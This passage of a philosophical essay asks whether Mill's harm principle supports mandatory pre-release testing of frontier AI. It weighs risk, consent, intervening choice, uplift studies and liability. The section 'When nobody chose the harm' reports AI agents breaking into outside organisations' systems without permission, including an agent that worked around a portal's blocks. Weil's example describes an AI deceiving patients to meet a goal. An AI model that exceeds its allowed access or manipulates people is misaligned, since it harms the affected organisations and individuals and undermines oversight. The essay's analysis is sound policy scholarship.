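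In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) accepts that pure risk causes no material harm, but argues that it can set back a person's interest in autonomy by narrowing the options open to them. He compares risk to a trap on a path. Even if a walker never takes that path or learns about the trap, they have one fewer safe route. Enough traps would leave them with hardly any.

Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city. Bowen asks which option the sleeping housemate lost, since she was not choosing anything at the time. He also points out that a baby has no autonomy to diminish, although it would be just as wrong to play roulette with a baby. Anthony Sebok, who reviewed Oberdiek's paper for the law website Jotwell, thinks it fails to explain how risk reduces autonomy. This problem is more obvious with the risks of AI.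 A trap closes only one path, but an engineered virus could reach people whichever path they chose, so it's hard to say which of their options a small chance of such a virus takes away.

Placani thinks that imposing a risk can harm people's dignity when it denies their moral status. But she limits her argument to people who impose a risk to bring about harm, without the victim's consent. Hardly any AI developer does this, so even if she is right, her view gives little support to a testing law.

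### Preventing harm without calling risk a harm

Drunk drivers can lose their licences even if they hit no one, but the people they passed on the way home cannot sue them for negligence. Adar and R. Perry explain in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) that a negligence claim fails without proof of actual harm, even if the defendant exposed the claimant to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They want to change that rule. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2024), would keep it, partly because she thinks risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Both sides can agree that the police should stop drunk drivers, because a ban on drunk driving does not depend on whether each drunk driver has harmed someone.

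On the harm-prevention reading of Mill's principle, the state can have a reason to forbid a risky act without showing that every instance of it harms someone. Suppose a thousand people each play one round of Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate, using a six-chamber revolver with one bullet. About 167 housemates die. A ban that everyone obeyed would save them, which gives the state a reason to forbid all thousand rounds. The state only has to show that such rounds sometimes kill and that forbidding them prevents deaths, not that the other 833 players harmed anyone.

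On the harm-prevention reading, a supporter of testing does not have to settle whether exposing people to a risk harms them. They can accept everything Perry says, as long as some untested releases would lead to deaths and tests would catch some of those releases. Bowen attributes the harmful-conduct reading to Mill. Anyone who accepts that reading has a reason to hope that Finkelstein is right, since her view would let the state count a reckless release as harmful even when no injury follows.

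In Russian roulette with one of six chambers loaded, the risk is known to be one in six. Nobody knows how many AI releases in a thousand are dangerous, and a few people think that none are. If they are right, tests would prevent no harm, and the harm principle would not support requiring them.

### How probable must the harm be?

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* gives legislators rules for conduct that might cause harm. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct. Legislators weigh the size of the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver may therefore take risks at a red light that a joyrider may not. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would tolerate risks up to the point of clear and present danger.

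Under that last rule, legislators have to weigh the value of releasing a model earlier, because a duty to test only delays its release until someone has checked it. AI developers could point out that a model that helps chemists find new drugs is valuable by anyone's standards. But if the tests take a month, the value to be weighed is that of releasing the model a month sooner. A month occasionally matters a great deal, for instance during an epidemic, but more often the company loses a month's lead over its competitors. Legislators have to weigh the full value of the model only if the state wants to keep it off the market after seeing the results.

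Feinberg's rules have no lower limit on probability, so a tiny chance of an enormous harm can qualify. Courts have also struggled to decide how small a chance is too small. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, about a chemical that causes leukaemia, the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court required regulators to show a significant risk. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal cancer was clearly too small and that one in a thousand might well be enough, but this left a very wide range unsettled. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, objects to the practice this decision encouraged. He argues that regulators should stop setting priorities by risk, understood as a statistical frequency, because risk in that sense is not a harm. His objection seems to leave them free to count the deaths a rule would prevent, which is also what the harm-prevention reading requires.

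Mill says that "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public takes a case out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law. He does not say what makes a risk definite, but he gives the example that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, while a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Most drunken shifts presumably pass without an emergency, so "definite" can't mean "likely". Mill contrasts such cases with "merely contingent" injuries to society, such as the bad example a drinker sets, which he thinks society should put up with for the sake of freedom. A definite risk therefore seems to be one that can be traced from particular conduct to a particular kind of damage.

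On that reading, a model that has given a tester step-by-step instructions for growing a dangerous virus poses a definite risk, even if nobody is likely to use it that way. But if a model is untested, all anyone can say is that it is powerful and that experts disagree about what such models might do. That looks more like a contingent injury. Requiring a definite risk might then block the tests that could show whether the risk is definite.

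The state usually needs less evidence to investigate than to prohibit, and I think this gets around the problem. A magistrate can authorise a search on evidence too weak to convict anyone. Similarly, a disputed chance of mass death could be enough to make a company test its model, while keeping the model off the market would need firmer evidence, such as a bad test result. The analogy is imperfect, because a magistrate needs grounds to suspect a particular house, whereas a threshold of computing power selects models for their size. Mill objected to the examinations of women under the Contagious Diseases Acts, but a company's software doesn't have the claim to privacy that a woman's body has.

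Investigating a risk doesn't always remove the doubt, either. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the Manhattan Project had three of them investigate. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. A law that only required investigation would have allowed both decisions. To prevent such decisions, it would also have to limit how much doubt may remain.

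Häggström wants developers to carry the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show convincingly before release that the risk is small. Someone who shares Mill's presumption in favour of liberty would put the burden on the state. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which is a good practical reason to make them produce the evidence, whichever side should lose if that evidence is unclear.

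### Small chances of enormous harms

In one paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström tries to work out how large a risk of killing everyone would be acceptable. He argues that the limit can't be zero, because even crossing the street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He therefore wouldn't object to a new AI model that had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation.

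One chance in a million is different. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, the average over a great many such gambles. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He thinks these expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he does not say that the calculation alone makes the release wrong. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have long argued about whether to trust such calculations. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of infinite happiness in heaven, however slim, outweighs everything a person could gain by not believing in God.

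A pollutant that gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, while an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone will almost certainly kill nobody. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but banning the pollutant will prevent actual deaths, and banning the model very probably won't. If the harm principle requires that a measure actually prevent harm, we can be confident only that it supports the pollutant ban. If reducing the risk of harm is enough, as it is on the version Holtug prefers, the principle can support both bans.

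Counting future generations makes the expected number of deaths far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be 10¹⁶ future people, so the same one-in-a-million chance comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy with this way of counting but now regards it as an impractical detour, because a threat to everyone alive today is reason enough to act. The harm principle gives a further reason to leave out possible future people, since it is unclear whether someone who never comes into existence has interests that could be set back.

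Some people would accept a much higher risk. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He gave his own as 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from some of them. This was his limit for AI development as a whole, not an estimate of the danger. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model carried its own 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases would be about 51% (1 − 0.98^35). To keep the total at 2%, the limit for each release would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

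This arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all models of a certain kind are lethal and a 98% chance that none are. Then the total risk stays at 2% however many companies release, and a few safe releases would be good evidence that none are lethal. The real risks are probably partly independent, because models share methods and flaws but each generation can also do things the previous one couldn't. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence about the next generation than one would like. Either way, a regulator who judges each release on its own could approve every one and still allow a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

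This all depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and expert estimates vary widely. Häggström thinks that current risk levels are "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. In a 2023 survey of several thousand AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. At the extremes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance below 0.01% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. Averaging these estimates would not produce a risk that Mill would call definite.

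The survey answers also concern the whole future of AI, or in some cases the rest of the century, whereas a testing law deals with one model at a time. An official therefore cannot use a survey to find out how dangerous next month's release is.

The case for compulsory testing does not depend on whether AI could wipe out humanity. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. That comes to 10 expected deaths, and neither the probability nor the death toll is extreme in the way that makes Pascal's wager suspicious. People insure their houses against events that are about as unlikely. These figures are invented, and anyone else's would be largely invented too, but an argument based on attacks of this size can draw on what testers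 actually measure.

### Could the public accept the risk?

A person who consents to a risk has less to complain about if it leads to harm. On Saunders's version of the harm principle, harm that a person has agreed to suffer gives the state no reason to interfere. So it matters whether the public has agreed, or could agree, to the risks of AI.

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who asks whether he should try to jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver did ask. In Häggström's view, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives his company's products may put at risk.

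It is far from clear how someone could get consent from everyone he puts at risk. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks may refuse the treatment. In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered extending this idea to projects that affect many people. If each person affected has a veto, one refusal is enough to stop a new airport or power line, and hardly any large project could go ahead. People could have a vote or a public hearing instead, but Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent, because individuals would have no right to opt out. Häggström adds that a veto for everyone would have halted the technological progress that has created so much of the world's wealth.

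A libertarian can't easily avoid the dilemma either. Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the act itself counts as a violation. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car. He considered a probability threshold that falls as the harm gets worse, much like Feinberg's rule, but saw that this fits badly with a theory of rights, on which stealing a penny is wrong although the loss is trivial.

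Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for engineering on this scale and turns to democratic consent instead. He argues that AI companies will upend work and most of social life even if their plans succeed without a catastrophe, and that they should not do so without the collective consent of the population. To him, this means elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know enough about it to judge. Writing in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

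When a majority votes to run a risk, the minority has not consented to it, and Mill wrote *On Liberty* partly to warn against the power of majorities. Some of the people at risk also have no vote. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, so an American election could settle what they may do, but a farmer in Kenya who cannot vote in it would face the same engineered virus.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe this kind of relationship in their account of the ethical risks of AI. They distinguish between people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it. Those who are exposed but have no say depend on those who decide and risk being dominated by them, even if the decisions turn out well. This complaint is about power and does not depend on the claim that risk is harm. They see difficulties in that claim, and give the example of a reckless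 driver who hits nobody and may have done wrong without doing harm. Someone who accepts Mill's principle therefore needs more than this argument to defend a testing law, but the argument can explain why the victims of a badly tested model would have more reason to feel aggrieved than a mountaineer who falls.

Other theories replace the requirement of consent with a requirement that the exchange of risks and benefits be fair. Hansson proposed in 2003 that people may expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another in danger, but they all get to travel by car. *Morality and Risk*, a thesis in moral philosophy, argues that a wide range of risks are permissible as long as whoever imposes them compensates those who bear them, for example by paying for the harm if it occurs.

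By this test AI companies have a weaker case than drivers, because most of the people they endanger can do little to endanger them. OpenAI can put a fisherman in Peru at risk, but he can't do much to OpenAI. The exchange can be fair only if he gets some other benefit, such as cheaper medicines or better weather forecasts. Perhaps he will, but people would not gain equally. A woman of seventy with an incurable cancer has good reason to want powerful AI soon, even at some risk, while her healthy granddaughter has sixty more years to lose and could wait. A company's shareholders gain more than either of them.

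Nobody has worked out whether the whole bargain is fair, and that may be impossible while estimates of the danger range from next to nothing to near certainty. It is easier to judge whether a company can fairly skip safety tests. The arrangement among drivers is fair partly because everyone has to keep their brakes in order, and a driver who refused would benefit from the system while making it more dangerous for the rest. If the burden of testing a model is small compared with the danger it removes, a company that skips the tests is in much the same position, and it can't appeal to the general benefits of AI, because people would get nearly all of those from a tested model too.

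## Is a developer answerable for harm done by users or by the model itself?

The harm principle is usually used to justify restraining the person who would do the harm. If a man poisons his neighbour with weedkiller, the police arrest him, not the garden centre that sold it. A testing law restrains the company that made the model, even though a customer may be the one who does the damage.

An AI model can contribute to harm in three ways. A user may misuse it, for instance to plan an attack. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Or many uses may each do a little damage that adds up to a lot. The developer has a different excuse in each case, and some are better than others.

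### When a user chooses to do harm

A developer accused of contributing to an attack can reply that the attacker chose to carry it out. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré put this argument in legal terms in *Causation in the Law*. If a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" act brings about the harm, and that person intends the harm or recklessly risks it, the law normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. By this rule, if a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, the chatbot's maker would normally not be criminally responsible for the deaths the terrorist causes.

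Most people assign blame in roughly this way, but it is hard to say why. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who found the source of the view "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called it "an intuition in search of a foundation". The paper offers a partial explanation. Suppose a builder carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks someone's property. The vandal wrongs the property's owner, but she also wrongs the builder by turning his carelessness into a cause of damage that he never wanted and may have to pay for.

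This explains why the vandal behaves worse than the builder, but it does not make the builder's carelessness any better. Bazargan-Forward thinks that if the vandal escapes, her victims can fairly demand compensation from the builder, though he leaves open whether her choice reduces the builder's responsibility. In his examples, someone has already acted wrongly by giving others an opportunity to do harm. A developer could reply that releasing a useful product is nothing like forgetting the keys, so the comparison works only if releasing a model without checking it is already careless.

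The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch asked when the law may restrict people because of what others may then choose to do, first in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) and later with A. P. Simester in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They call a harm remote when conduct leads to it only through something further, such as another person's choice. Von Hirsch and Simester think that Feinberg's rules for weighing risks are not enough for remote harms, and that legislators must also show that it is fair to hold one person responsible for another's decision.

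Begging shows why von Hirsch and Simester add this condition. On the "broken windows" theory of crime, a beggar who sits quietly on a pavement signals to robbers that nobody polices the street. If that is true, banning begging might prevent robberies, but the beggar has neither robbed anyone nor encouraged anyone to. Dennis Baker objects to such bans in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. Von Hirsch and Simester would ask whether the beggar is normatively involved in the robber's choice, and he clearly isn't, unlike someone who urges another person to commit a crime.

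Most AI developers don't endorse their users' crimes. A company that forbids attacks in its terms of use and trains its model to refuse such requests doesn't endorse what an attacker does with it. So von Hirsch and Simester's argument counts heavily against convicting a developer of its customers' crimes. It counts less against a testing law, which makes the developer answer for failing to examine its own product, whatever its customers do later. A beggar whose presence attracts robbers could prevent the robberies only by giving up his place on the pavement, whereas a developer under a testing law can go on selling models that pass.

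Other laws already require people to guard against strangers' choices. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that a nuclear plant operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to answer for misuse in a similar way. Someone who steals uranium makes a free choice, but the operator still has a duty to lock the store because it controls something dangerous that the thief could not easily get elsewhere.

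American courts have gone further with ordinary shopkeepers. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, discussed in *Proximate Cause Explained*, a New York court held a shop owner answerable for a child's injury that occurred months after he sold an air gun to a boy, even though several people, including the boy's mother, had acted in between. The case is a weak precedent for AI because children rarely make the free and informed choices that Hart and Honoré had in mind, while most terrorists are adults.

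### Would the attacker have managed without the model?

If an attacker would have done just as well with a search engine, the developer has contributed nothing to the harm, and we don't need to ask whether the attacker's own choice relieves the developer of responsibility. To measure a model's contribution, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the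 internet and the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and neither group received any teaching in the biology.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success.

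The trial doesn't show that models are useless to a would-be attacker. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But they simplified some tasks and provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

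Models help novices much more with work done on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model gives them a wrong answer, and that people learn manual skills better by watching. Both of their groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer who wants to show that its product contributes little to biological attacks would therefore do better to cite a laboratory trial than a written test, provided the trial used the model it plans to sell.

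Even if a model helps attackers, it may be impossible to tell which attacks succeeded because of it. Suppose 20 attacks would succeed without a model and 28 succeed with one, the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimate. The model made the difference in eight attacks, but nobody can tell which eight. Assuming the model never made an attack fail, the chance that a given successful attack depended on it is 8 in 28, or about 29%. That chance exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the number of successes.

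A court that asked whether the model had probably made the difference would therefore have to clear the developer of all 28 attacks, as the House of Lords cleared the hospital in *Hotson*. A legislator does not face this problem, because on the harm-prevention reading the state has a reason to act if tests would prevent some of the eight, even if no one could ever identify the victims.

### When nobody chose the harm

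Several AI agents entered outside organisations' computers without permission in 2026. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure but did no physical damage. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and reported it to European regulators. Under the EU's code of practice, such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

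OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the worst case, a model took login details and reached several hundred rows of data at a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another model put a harmful program online, 15 outside computers ran it, and the model used what the program collected to enter a security company's systems. A third model got into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was not part of the exercise. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

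Anthropic believed it had given the models an exercise with no internet access, but there was a mistake in an environment belonging to its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is generous to Irregular but stops short of accepting sole responsibility. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic also said the models had done what the tests asked, mostly in the false belief that their targets were simulated. So these models exceeded their instructions only in a loose sense.

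Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A model that can break into a company during a test could presumably do so afterwards.

Australia's case comes closest to a model exceeding its instructions. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, after the portal blocked some of its requests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information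 "not particularly sensitive". KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes him as saying of the agent, "It wasn't asked to".

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament. Of the companies involved in these incidents, OpenAI came closest to accepting responsibility, but this breach did the least damage.

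Nobody appears to have been physically injured in these incidents. The Medicare breach resembles Feinberg's example of a trespass that wrongs the owner of a field without harming him, except that officials had to close the portal, move the data and spend weeks investigating. The companies that lost login details and data suffered a clearer setback. None of the incidents comes close to a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it. They show that models can break into strangers' systems without being asked, but not how likely such a model is to kill anyone.

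Harm that a model does unprompted creates a problem for the objection from intervening choice. Hart and Honoré's rule excuses the first person because a second person freely chooses to do harm. Nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Medicare, and no customer did either. In Bazargan-Forward's second bulldozer example, a builder leaves the parking brake off on a night when forecasters expect a gale. The wind pushes the bulldozer into someone's property, and the builder can't blame a vandal. The developer of a model that breaks into a hospital unprompted is in much the same position.

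An agent must be able to bear responsibility before it can take any off the developer, even if an agent that works around a blocked request acts much more like a vandal than like the wind. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes how lawyers trace an injury back through its causes until they reach one that can bear the responsibility. A model owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone, and there is little point in fining it. Lawyers must therefore look further back, to the people who trained or deployed the model. If a bank deploys an agent that attacks another bank, some of the responsibility may fall on the first bank, especially if it switched off safeguards. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had both trained and deployed the model.

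A developer might instead blame the victim for weak security. Marles conceded that the Medicare data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence". But Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm can't relieve another of responsibility for causing it. On that view, the portal's weakness would not excuse OpenAI. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, thinks Simester has not yet made the case for preferring this view to the more familiar one, on which a later event can sometimes break the chain of causation. Even on the familiar view, though, the omission would have to be extraordinary, and failing to fix a security hole in old government software is not extraordinary.

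A developer can still say that it neither intended nor foresaw what its model did. That excuse has weakened since April, because every large developer has now read about Hugging Face, but it seems to have worked so far. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach broke no current law, and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia is now considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. A developer that has to test its model before release will find it hard to claim ignorance.

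### "A rival would release it anyway"

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help someone sabotage a power grid. Its lawyers point out that a competitor will release a similar model next month, so the victims would be no better off if the company held back. The company then seems to harm nobody under the comparative account of harm, which holds that something harms you only if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been.

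The same reasoning would excuse people who are obviously guilty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. On a simple comparative account of harm, neither has harmed him, even though together they killed him. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

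Others revise the definition of harm instead. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, observe that no existing definition handles all the examples philosophers have raised, and they base theirs on what actually causes the bad outcome. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account that compares the victim's situation after the event with their situation before it, not with what it would have been without the event. On either approach, a company whose model was used in an attack can't escape responsibility by pointing to another model the attacker might have used. If the attacker did use a competitor's model, the competitor is answerable instead.

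The excuse that a competitor would release an equally dangerous model a month later works better as an argument against a testing law than as a defence of the developer. If the state held back only one company's model, it would prevent only the attacks that would have happened in that month. But a testing law applies to the competitor too. If each company would hold back only if the others did, a general rule is the obvious remedy, and the excuse becomes an argument for the law. A national law would not reach a developer abroad who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and it would prevent less to the extent that such developers keep up.

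It also matters whether the competitor's model already exists. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a weapon only if public sources don't offer the same help, so a dangerous model that anyone can already download may reduce what the next one adds. A company that relies on this has to know that its own model adds nothing new, which it can find out only by testing both models.

### When small effects add up

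Exhaust from a million cars can poison a city, even though no single car's exhaust makes anyone ill. Feinberg calls this an accumulative harm. Any single driver can truthfully say that the air would be just as bad if he had walked, but the state still limits and tests each car's emissions. Von Hirsch treats accumulation as a kind of remote harm, separate from cases where someone else's choice intervenes. The driver can't say that someone else did the damage, only that his part in it is tiny. The best reply is Mill's, that the driver still owes his share of the common burden.

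Some of the damage from AI probably accumulates from many small contributions. If a hundred models each make fraud slightly cheaper, together they may cause a large rise in the number of pensioners who lose their savings, even if no single model has a noticeable effect. Most of the developers could then say that their own model hardly mattered.

Exhaust tests work because scientists know roughly how much of a given gas makes people ill, and a machine can measure how much of it a car emits. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much fraud a model adds. The ability that lets a model write a convincing letter from a fake bank also lets it write one from a real bank, so there is no separate harmful ability to remove. In most of these cases, the harm also depends on a fraudster's choice. An official could test whether a model will write a fraudulent letter, but users can get almost any capable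 model to write one, so she could not use the result to decide which models to hold back.

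## Must the state wait until someone has been harmed?

Mill thought it "one of the undisputed functions of government" to take precautions against crime as well as to punish it. He held that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in to stop it, and that the state may also guard against accidents. A company therefore can't show that a testing law is unjustified just by pointing out that its models haven't harmed anyone yet.

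But Mill adds that governments abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it. To act before anyone has committed a crime, an official needs only to argue that some activity might help a criminal, and Mill thought one could fairly argue this about almost anything people do. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly argues that if lawmakers treat AI as one object instead of a system with several layers, a risk in any layer can justify oversight of the whole.

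Mill argues that the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poison also has useful purposes, he looks for rules that obstruct murderers and hardly anyone else. The state may require a label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the product is poisonous. It should not demand a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would always make poison more expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get. He prefers what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence". The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and amount of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. Giving these details would take an honest buyer only a few minutes, and the record would help trace a murderer.

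A duty to publish a model's test results resembles the warning label on poisons, and Mill would probably have accepted it. But a label mainly protects the buyer, and does nothing for a hospital attacked by someone who has read it. The register of poison sales protects other people, and its nearest equivalent for AI is a record of who uses a model's dangerous abilities and for what. Such a record would reveal far more about someone than a note that he once bought arsenic, and nobody can keep one for a model whose weights people download and run at home.

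A licence is closer to the doctor's certificate, because legitimate users may have to do without the product. It is somewhat less burdensome, though, since every buyer of poison would need a certificate, while a developer would need only one licence for a model with millions of users. A test that delays a release by a few weeks burdens those users even less. Mill objected to the certificate because it burdened innocent buyers, not because it came before any harm, so his objection applies to a test only to the extent that the test is slow or expensive.

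The register also deters only people who fear the police. That was good enough when a bottle of arsenic could kill a household, but Mill does not consider a poison that could kill a city. A record of who bought it would come too late to prevent the deaths.

Mill accepts heavier restrictions on people with a bad record. Someone convicted of violence while drunk may come under a special rule against drinking that applies to him alone. By analogy, the state could impose stricter duties on companies whose models have already broken into strangers' systems. These duties would be easy to justify, but they would not cover a new company whose first model was dangerous.

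### Release first, pay for the damage later

The main alternative to a testing law is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already does this to some extent. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer who neglects this duty is liable for negligence. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

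Liability fits the harmful-conduct reading of Mill better than compulsory testing does, because a company whose model harms nobody pays no damages and faces no delay. Anthropic favoured this approach in 2024, when it asked California's lawmakers to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", though its own 2026 draft bill would require developers to test their models.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared holding companies liable for harm after it happens with regulating safety in advance. Liability works better where companies know more about the risks than officials do, and it saves effort because courts deal only with accidents that happen. Regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or would often escape being sued. All of these conditions hold for frontier AI, so the choice depends on which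 matter most.

A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes matters most in catastrophes. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball on Hyperdimensional, imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's value at $800 billion. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Even that would cover only two-fifths of the damage, and the company's value would fall after such an attack. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt a company, a loss ten times bigger costs its shareholders nothing extra, because they can lose only what they invested. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider the full amount unfair.

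Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The patients' injuries are limited enough to compensate, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system might do so on a much larger scale. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

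This works only if near misses are common. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the courts can charge up to $10 trillion before each catastrophe. If there are ten, they can charge only $100 billion, far too little to make a company take a $5 trillion disaster seriously. Weil accepts this and says the state may have to approve models before release if warnings turn out to be rare. The break-ins of 2026 are warnings of a kind, but the Australian government's losses from the Medicare breach would not support a large claim for damages.

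Some harms cannot be undone. Damages cannot compensate the dead, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Common Dreams' article infers that only licensing and testing beforehand can deal with catastrophes. This inference is a little hasty, because liability is also meant to deter. A haulage company that expects to pay for fatal crashes has a reason to prevent them. Deterrence fails when the harm is irreversible and the damages exceed what the company can pay. Once a company has published a model's weights, paying damages for one attack also doesn't prevent another.

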